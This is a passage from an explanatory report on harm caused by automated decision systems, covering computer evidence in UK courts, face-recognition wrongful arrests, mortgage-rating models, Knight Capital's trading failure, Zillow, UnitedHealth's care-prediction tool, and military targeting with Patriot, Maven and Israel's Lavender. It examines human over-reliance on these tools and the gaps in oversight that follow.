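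Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to change the law through amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill. One in February 2026 would have restored section 69. A milder one in March would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required the court to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This largely met the objection about cost, because most routine records would have been admitted as before. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, added that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their courts still functioned. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could challenge a system they had no access to, a problem that the milder amendment left to future court rules.

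Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments after the minister, Baroness Levitt, offered to deal with the matter through rules of procedure. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with conditions that the law already sets for hearsay, meaning statements made outside court. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), took effect in October and contained nothing on computer evidence, so the presumption remained in force after the scandal.

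A draft US rule would go further for machine output offered without an expert witness. If a human expert would otherwise have had to give the evidence, the output would have to pass the same reliability test as an expert's testimony (U.S. Courts, 2025). Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

### Why a face search finds lookalikes

Unlike Horizon's figures, which suggested that a crime had happened, face recognition suggests who committed one. The software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for every face in a database, and ranks the closest matches. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells such software, points out that somebody always ranks first, even when the culprit isn't in the database.

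Large databases make this worse. Suppose the software confuses two strangers only once in a million comparisons. If police already have a suspect and compare one photograph, a chance match is very unlikely. If they search *N* photographs of innocent people instead, with an error rate of *f* per comparison, they can expect *N* × *f* false matches, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

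If a face recognition system wrongly matches one photograph in a million, a search of a million photographs has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. A search of ten million would produce ten on average. The same resemblance is therefore strong evidence against someone police already suspected for other reasons, but weak evidence if only the search connects that person to the crime. Blurred security footage raises the error rate.

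Live face recognition usually compares passers-by with a much shorter list of wanted people. A trial in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. Police there reported an error rate of 0.0009% of faces scanned, but for someone stopped because of an alert, the relevant rate is eight in 209, or about 4%. That is still low enough for the tool to be useful, provided the officer then checks who the person is.

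### How a lead becomes an identification

US police forces commonly tell officers to treat a facial recognition match as a lead, meaning a reason to investigate somebody. But an arrest requires probable cause, which is reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Officers risk arresting the wrong person if they treat a second look at the face as confirmation of the lead.

In 2025 police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw money from banks. Face recognition pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge seems to have relied on the match and on a comparison with Lipps's driving licence photo and social media accounts. Police then swore a statement of probable cause.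 Lipps spent about four months in jail in Tennessee before being taken to North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Her bank records showed purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she was free by Christmas Eve. By then her bills had gone unpaid, and she lost her house, car and dog as a result.

The officer's comparison added little, because the software had picked Lipps for looking like the woman in the video. The same kind of resemblance can mislead a witness. In Jacksonville, Florida, software rated Jalil Richardson an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car in April 2025. That figure measured how alike two images were, not the probability that Richardson was the seller. Investigators then showed a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work, but he spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors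 dropped the charges in May 2026, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is suing over another arrest in the area, argues that such line-ups are tainted from the start. Police choose the other faces because they resemble the suspect, whereas the software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit. An honest witness is therefore likely to pick the software's candidate. That choice does not independently confirm the match, because the same resemblance can mislead both the software and the witness.

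The Jacksonville sheriff's office denied that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. *Reason* could identify only one other investigative step, the line-up. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) likewise attributes the wrongful arrests there to police treating search results as probable cause.

Since 2019, US police have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after false matches, according to the ACLU. This is a minimum because it includes only cases that became public. Nobody knows how many searches police ran in that time, so the count cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

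### What police changed

Detroit's police made the most detailed changes, in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested for stealing watches. They now need evidence independent of the software's lead to seek an arrest warrant. They may not put somebody in a photo line-up because of a match alone, which addresses the problem in Richardson's case. The settlement also required training and a review of past cases.

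Eurasia Review proposes testing such evidence by setting aside the software's suggestion and seeing what else connects the person to the crime. In Lipps's case, almost nothing did. Many Horizon prosecutions would have failed the same test, because only Horizon's figures indicated that any money was missing.

A written policy does not guarantee that officers will apply the test. According to Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit, police in Florence, Kentucky, already had a rule that a match could not establish identity when a detective had him arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the lawsuit go ahead in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion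 by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects US police from such claims. Officers who skip the independent check may therefore have to defend themselves in court, which gives them a stronger incentive to do it than an internal policy does.

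## Models that trade, price and rate for firms

A firm that relies on a faulty model usually loses its own money, so it has more reason than a welfare agency or a prosecutor to find the fault. Lenders that profited from credit scoring had this incentive. But a loss helps a firm correct its model only if the firm still has time to react, and a firm may not notice losses that fall on its customers.

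### Loans that default together

Before 2008, US banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. They divided each pool into slices called tranches. If borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche lost money first and the highest last. Credit rating agencies, which grade debts by how likely they are to go unpaid, used computer models to rate the tranches from AAA downwards. Investors delegated much of their judgement to these ratings. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, cites a survey in which 74% of US fund managers could buy only securities that met a minimum rating.

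A tranche's safety depends on whether the loans default together. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. One investor bears the first default, and a second loses money only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the second investor loses money 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, that rises to 10%, the same as for either bond alone, so pooling has not reduced the risk.

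Suppose 100 loans each have a 5% chance of default in a given year, and an investor loses money only if more than ten default. If defaults are independent, the investor loses money about 1% of the time. But suppose each loan's chance of default is 32% in one year out of ten and 2% in the other nine. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), but the investor now loses money about 10% of the time.

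| | Independent defaults | One bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defaults | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of more than 10 defaults | About 1% | About 10% |
| Chance of more than 20 defaults | About 1 in 50 million | Almost 10% |

The difference is easy to miss in past data. In nine years out of ten, an analyst would see about two defaults instead of the expected five and might conclude that the loans were safer than the model assumed.

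Banks then pooled tranches from many mortgage pools and divided them again into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Suppose a bank collects 100 tranches like the one above, each from a different pool. If defaults are independent, about one of them fails in an average year, so a new top tranche is almost perfectly safe. But if a bad year affects every pool, all 100 fail at once, and pooling them again gives investors no protection.

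This second round also magnifies small errors. Coval and colleagues simulated a CDO built on 40 pools of 100 bonds. When each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, the CDO's middle tranche earned an AAA rating. Raising that chance to 10% halved the tranche's expected payoff.

### Predicted and actual defaults

The table compares the default rates that the rating agency Standard & Poor's assumed in June 2006 with the actual rates MacKenzie gives for US subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007. Subprime loans go to people with weak credit records.

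| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

One housing crash hit all the securities, so these results are closer to a single test than to thousands of separate ones, and they do not prove that every assumed rate was wrong by the same factor. But if 56.1% of BBB securities defaulted in a crash and none defaulted at any other time, an average rate of 0.488% would require a crash in only 0.9% of three-year periods. That is about once in 345 years, and the Great Depression had begun less than 80 years before.

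Standard & Poor's and its rival Moody's did assume that defaults were linked, and used a correlation of about 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan. This seemed cautious, since one estimate based on losses from 1995 to 2002 had put the correlation between pools of home loans at just 0.06. But house prices rose nationally in those years, so the data contained nothing like the bad year in the example.

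MacKenzie argues that how the agencies divided their work helped hide the problem. One group rated mortgage securities, and another rated CDOs, taking the first group's ratings as given without examining the underlying loans. Both groups gave credit for spreading risk across many borrowers, although the first round of pooling had already achieved most of the benefit.

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency calculated the correlation from the underlying mortgages out of curiosity and got about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they thought their method was simplistic and they were not responsible for rating these securities. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that assuming a correlation of even 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to create CDOs from BBB tranches.

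The agencies also had a financial motive, because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Internal emails that a US Senate committee released in 2010 show concern about market share. But the agencies had the same motive when they rated CDOs made from tranches of other corporate CDOs, and there a single group rated both layers and did examine the underlying debts. The division of labour between rating groups therefore seems to have mattered as well as the fees.

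In October 2008, the International Monetary Fund estimated losses of $290 billion on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities. Falling house prices and careless lending caused the defaults, but the ratings helped concentrate the losses in large banks and insurers. Bank supervisors have since issued rules on how banks should test their models.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rating models' errors took years to appear. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its error did not involve a forecast. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*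 (2013).

In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped the function from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders if it ran.

In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS so its customers could join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician mistakenly copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

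At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's computers began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. They looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

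Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in others. The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it and the monitoring screen did not display it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than one second, too fast for a human supervisor to enforce it, though a simple program could have. Staff had the authority to stop SMARS throughout, but that authority was of little use without a rule agreed in advance to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards.

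The SEC found that a written procedure for double-checking the update could have prevented the incident. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send faulty orders. In its compliance reviews, it listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

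According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the regulator's first action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight did not admit or deny the findings.

### Zillow and the sellers who knew more

Zillow, a US property website, is known for its automated estimates of house prices. In 2018 it began to buy homes itself, make repairs and resell them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in that year's third-quarter results, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly in the following quarter.

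A buyer in this position faces a selection problem even if its model is accurate on average. Suppose the model values 100 similar-looking homes at $300,000 each. Half are really worth $310,000, and half are worth $290,000 because of damp or noisy neighbours, which the data do not record. The owners know which kind they have. If the company offers $300,000 to everyone, perhaps 40 of the 50 owners of worse homes accept, but only 10 of the 50 owners of better ones. The 50 homes it buys are worth an average of

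(40 × $290,000 + 10 × $310,000) ÷ 50 = $294,000.

The company overpays by $6,000 per home it buys, although its valuations of all 100 homes were right on average, because owners use private information to decide whether to accept its offers. A test on past sales would not reveal this, because those sales did not depend on who accepted the company's offers. Lower offers reduce the loss on each home but drive away more owners of good homes.

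Zillow also had to forecast what a home would sell for several months later. US house prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, then grew more slowly later in the year. This is an example of drift, in which the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome changes after the firm builds the model. Zillow was then buying homes much faster than it was selling them, so thousands of homes were exposed to the same forecasting error. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices.

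Zillow's accounts do not separate the cost of selection from the cost of drift. Selection would have produced a steady loss on each purchase, which a firm could detect by buying slowly and comparing resale prices with its forecasts. Drift better explains why the losses grew so suddenly. Zillow discovered its mistake within months because it had to resell the homes.

### A care forecast in US health insurance

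An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, so the error does not appear as a loss in its accounts. Patients have accused UnitedHealth of relying on such errors. UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance through which older Americans receive government-funded health benefits. Its subsidiary NaviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

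The lawsuit, Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, began in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and cut off payment for care that patients still needed. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Even if both figures are right, the reversal rate may overstate the share of all denials that were wrong, as with the fraud appeals in Michigan. But the figures would still suggest that appeals corrected few of the errors.

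According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported from internal documents that staff had a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide. If the target applied to each patient, staff could have changed a projected stay of 20 days by less than five hours, so the projection would in effect have set the length of the stay. If it applied to an average over many patients, staff would have had more freedom, because a longer stay for one patient could offset a shorter one for another.

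No court had ruled on these allegations by August 2026. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith, as Becker's, a trade publication, reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the surviving claims depend on who made those decisions rather than on how accurate the forecasts were.

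UnitedHealth asked the judge to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The judge refused in September 2025, according to Becker's report *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The two sides had not agreed on any facts by then, according to their *Joint Status Report* (2025) from that month. In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

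Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs then had until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence on whether they could sue on behalf of all affected members. In August the parties were still arguing about damages. The plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance. Their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, which limits claims that challenge prices a company has filed with a regulator.

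### When many firms use one model

Knight's fault was confined to its own software, although its orders moved share prices for everyone. But when many firms use the same model, they share its mistakes. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. A good applicant who tries all three has a 0.1% chance of three refusals if the lenders' errors are independent, but a 10% chance if they all use the same model and data. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender would see the difference in its own figures.

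Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a model can make firms worse off as a group even when the model is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In an invented example, two firms, picking in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms can use their own recruiters, who rank the applicants independently, or a shared algorithm.

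| Position of the good applicant | Shared algorithm | Each firm's own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% |
| Second | 20% | 30% |
| Last | 20% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two applicants on the same list, so one of them gets the good applicant 80% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the firm that picks first succeeds 50% of the time. When it fails, the other firm has a 65% chance. This consists of the 50% chance that its recruiters put the good applicant first, plus half of the 30% chance that they put the good applicant second, since the first firm may already have hired the person ranked above. The overall chance is

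0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 82.5%.

But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm, because going back to its own recruiters while its rival kept the algorithm would cut its chance of hiring the good applicant from 40% to 38%. Each firm's sensible choice therefore leads to a slightly worse result for both. A much more accurate algorithm would remove the problem, because its better rankings would outweigh the loss of a second opinion.

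The best evidence of harm from shared models comes from the mortgage ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, point out that banks designed many similar CDOs using the agencies' models, so any mistake in a model affected all of them. More than 80% of the tranches they studied had ratings from two or three agencies, but a second rating added little independent evidence because Standard & Poor's and Moody's each rated at least 85% of CDOs and made nearly the same assumption about correlation.

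The ratings also helped to displace the specialist investors who had traditionally bought the riskier BBB tranches and examined the loans behind them. By 2005 and 2006, according to a contemporary estimate that MacKenzie cites, CDOs were buying about 90% of newly issued BBB subprime tranches. CDO managers sometimes disliked the quality of the tranches on offer, but they had to buy something to earn their fees. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, began to model the underlying mortgages itself around 2006 and got more pessimistic results. It later cut its exposure to mortgages, though MacKenzie could not establish whether the model prompted this.

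There is less evidence about shared errors in hiring, lending or insurance, partly because firms seldom disclose which models they use. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech. For some people, every available system gave wrong results, so switching supplier would not have helped them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

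## Military targeting and air defence

An air-defence crew may have one minute to decide whether an object on the radar is a missile, compared with the 45 minutes Knight Capital's staff had to stop a faulty program. An army has good reason to let a computer do most of the judging, since the crew may die if they stop to check. Armed forces now also use computers to help choose targets for planned attacks, where commanders set the deadline themselves.

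### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to fight the start of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the objects on the radar are much easier to confuse. Hawley warned against relying on automation in air defence in a 1992 paper. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members.

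The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The computer's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification device, which answers a coded signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault that the pilot and navigator did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the battery's crew knew little about other air traffic. They had about a minute to decide,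 and the rules let them fire in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed.

As a safeguard, commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that the system, though still in automatic mode, could not fire until somebody made them ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare for a shot. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and hit a US Navy F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

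### What the official review found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

The two mistaken shootings made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, although they amounted to only about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of engagements. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited that kind of heavy attack, but the Army used them when there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles in the sky.

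The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the software. It taught them mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms, so they had little practice at doubting what the screen showed. The Defense Science Board recommended more human oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for better data-sharing between air-defence units and repairs to the military's identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises. The Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

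Hawley doubts that more oversight is enough, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing happens. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much, and similar mistakes occurred in later tests.

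After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. No more missiles came during the invasion, so the restriction did no harm that time. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against mass missile attacks, when an operator who checked every shot could not keep up.

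### How Maven supports targeting

Planned strikes on fixed sites leave time for checks that a Patriot crew cannot make. The US military now prepares many of these strikes with Maven, which has two main parts, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The first is computer vision software that picks out objects such as vehicles in drone video and satellite images. US forces introduced it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The second is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that brings different sources of information together on one screen.

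The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it can suggest targets and help staff rank them and work out the weapons and fuel needed for a strike. Officers decide what to attack. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for the system.

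Albergotti reports that Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using Maven in an Army corps could match a targeting cell that needed about 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. These comparisons measure how much work staff did, but not how many targets were correct.

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since then. The figures apply only to recognising objects in images, whereas the military often identifies fixed buildings from a database.

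According to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, the US first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Maven's use then grew quickly. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, by a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven supported nearly all of the US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

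### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during the school day. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base and gained public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still classified it as part of the base.

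One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, using satellite images about seven years old, but did not update the entry.

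US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had much less time than usual to check them. The school went through Maven with the other sites and came out as a recommended target for the first day, according to The Free Press Journal's account of a Bloomberg investigation. US Central Command, which ran the operation, reviewed the targets beforehand. It is not clear whether anyone ordered target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind each target.

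Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the old classification would not have found the mistake. When several reviewers rely on the same record, their approvals are little better than a single approval. The same problem arises when a photo line-up is built around a face-recognition match.

Staff whose job was to protect civilians might have checked other sources. According to ProPublica, about 200 people once did this work across the US military, but around 90% of the programme had gone by the start of the war. Central Command's team of ten had shrunk to one, though it refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. Under the old system, these specialists would have mapped where civilians lived and worked and updated the list of sites that US forces must not strike. None of them reviewed the school, and the rules did not require them to.

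A full team might still have missed it. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, said staff knew the no-strike list was out of date even before the cuts. The cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the list.

Some Central Command staff also seem to have expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that staff had been relying on a check that Maven did not perform, or did not perform well enough.

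Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iran's government gives a figure of 168, the Arms Control Association more than 170, and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) at least 175. Airwars' count is the best documented because it consists of named people, but Iran has restricted reporting and no complete public list exists.

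### Human error or reliance on AI?

Officials and investigators have given accounts that seem to conflict.

| Who | Cause of the strike | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Former officers and others familiar with the campaign, in March 2026 | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Not to blame, and might have caught the mistake |
| Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry, speaking later to Bloomberg | Old intelligence, a rushed schedule and cuts to civilian protection | Staff relied on it too much |
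| Palantir | The company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it | No evidence that its software was responsible |

These accounts are mostly compatible. The March sources were explaining how the wrong classification, which predated Maven, arose. The investigators were also asking why nobody caught it, and the software mattered there because people thought it was doing a job that it was not. No published evidence shows that Maven chose the school independently of the military's own records.

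Crootof blames the Pentagon rather than AI and compares Minab with earlier US strikes, such as the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Just Security also cites the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, for which US planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. Armed forces can make this kind of mistake without AI, but that does not excuse the way they use it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can make existing failures worse by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgement.

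The division of responsibility made the mistake easier to miss. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the records, Central Command staff expected Maven to find faults in them, and Palantir says finding faults was not its job. Officers had the formal authority to reject the target and a duty to verify it. But if each group assumes somebody else has checked whether a record is current, an outdated record can effectively determine what gets bombed.

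The Pentagon's own report would help to settle how much each failure contributed. Officials said in October that it had been almost complete for months, but advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release had been reported by early December. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand it over. After a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

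### How speed affects human review

Faster targeting can increase the number of decisions and reduce the time available for each. Suppose a list contains *N* targets, a share *q* of them are wrongly classified, and reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

*N* × *q* × (1 − *d*).

If 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, a list of 100 targets leads to 0.1 mistaken strikes on average. If the list grows to 1,000 and the reviewers, now in a hurry, catch only half of the errors, it leads to 5. Mistaken strikes increase fiftyfold, although the share of wrong entries is still 1%.

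Cutting staff has a similar effect. Ten reviewers who each work 60 hours have 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while one reviewer has less than four. Even four minutes might have been enough in Minab if someone had the task of looking, because the school had been online for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

Commanders could use the hours that Maven saves to check each target more carefully, as the child-protection teams seem to have done with the time their score saved. In the opening days of the Iran war, commanders instead used Maven's speed to strike a very large number of targets.

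The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. The Patriot crew had one minute because they thought a missile was coming at them. The school was a fixed building, and the US chose when to start the attack. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting in an emergency.

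A UN investigation concluded that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. According to Just Security's earlier analysis, a mistake caused by old records was unlikely to meet the standard of intent for a war crime, and dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, was a more realistic charge.

### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

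The best-known reports of hurried review come from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage of the war had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said the army had checked a sample and found that about 90% of those marked were linked to militant groups. Some officers said they spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

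If those figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have had no such link. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that each person was male would miss nearly all the mistakes, because a wrongly marked man would pass.

The officers also said that in the first weeks commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The system did not set this limit, but the limit made its false positives far more harmful, because a strike on the wrong man could also kill his family and neighbours.

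The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law. It has been more open about the Gospel, a system that suggests buildings and other sites to attack, and said in 2023 that the Gospel helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, said that year that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day.

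Both sides of the dispute say that a person approved each target, but they disagree about how much that person did. The military has not published how long analysts spent on each name or how many names they rejected, which could largely settle the matter.

The errors at Minab and in Gaza also differ in kind. An up-to-date image or an internet search could have corrected the classification of the Minab school. When a man's contacts resemble a militant's, there may be no similar record to show whether he is one, so an automatic cross-check would help less with a list of people than with a list of buildings.

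Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has likewise said that humans make the final decisions about US strikes, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express. His statement describes formal authority but does not show how much an officer knew about a target before approving it.

### Could such systems reduce civilian harm?

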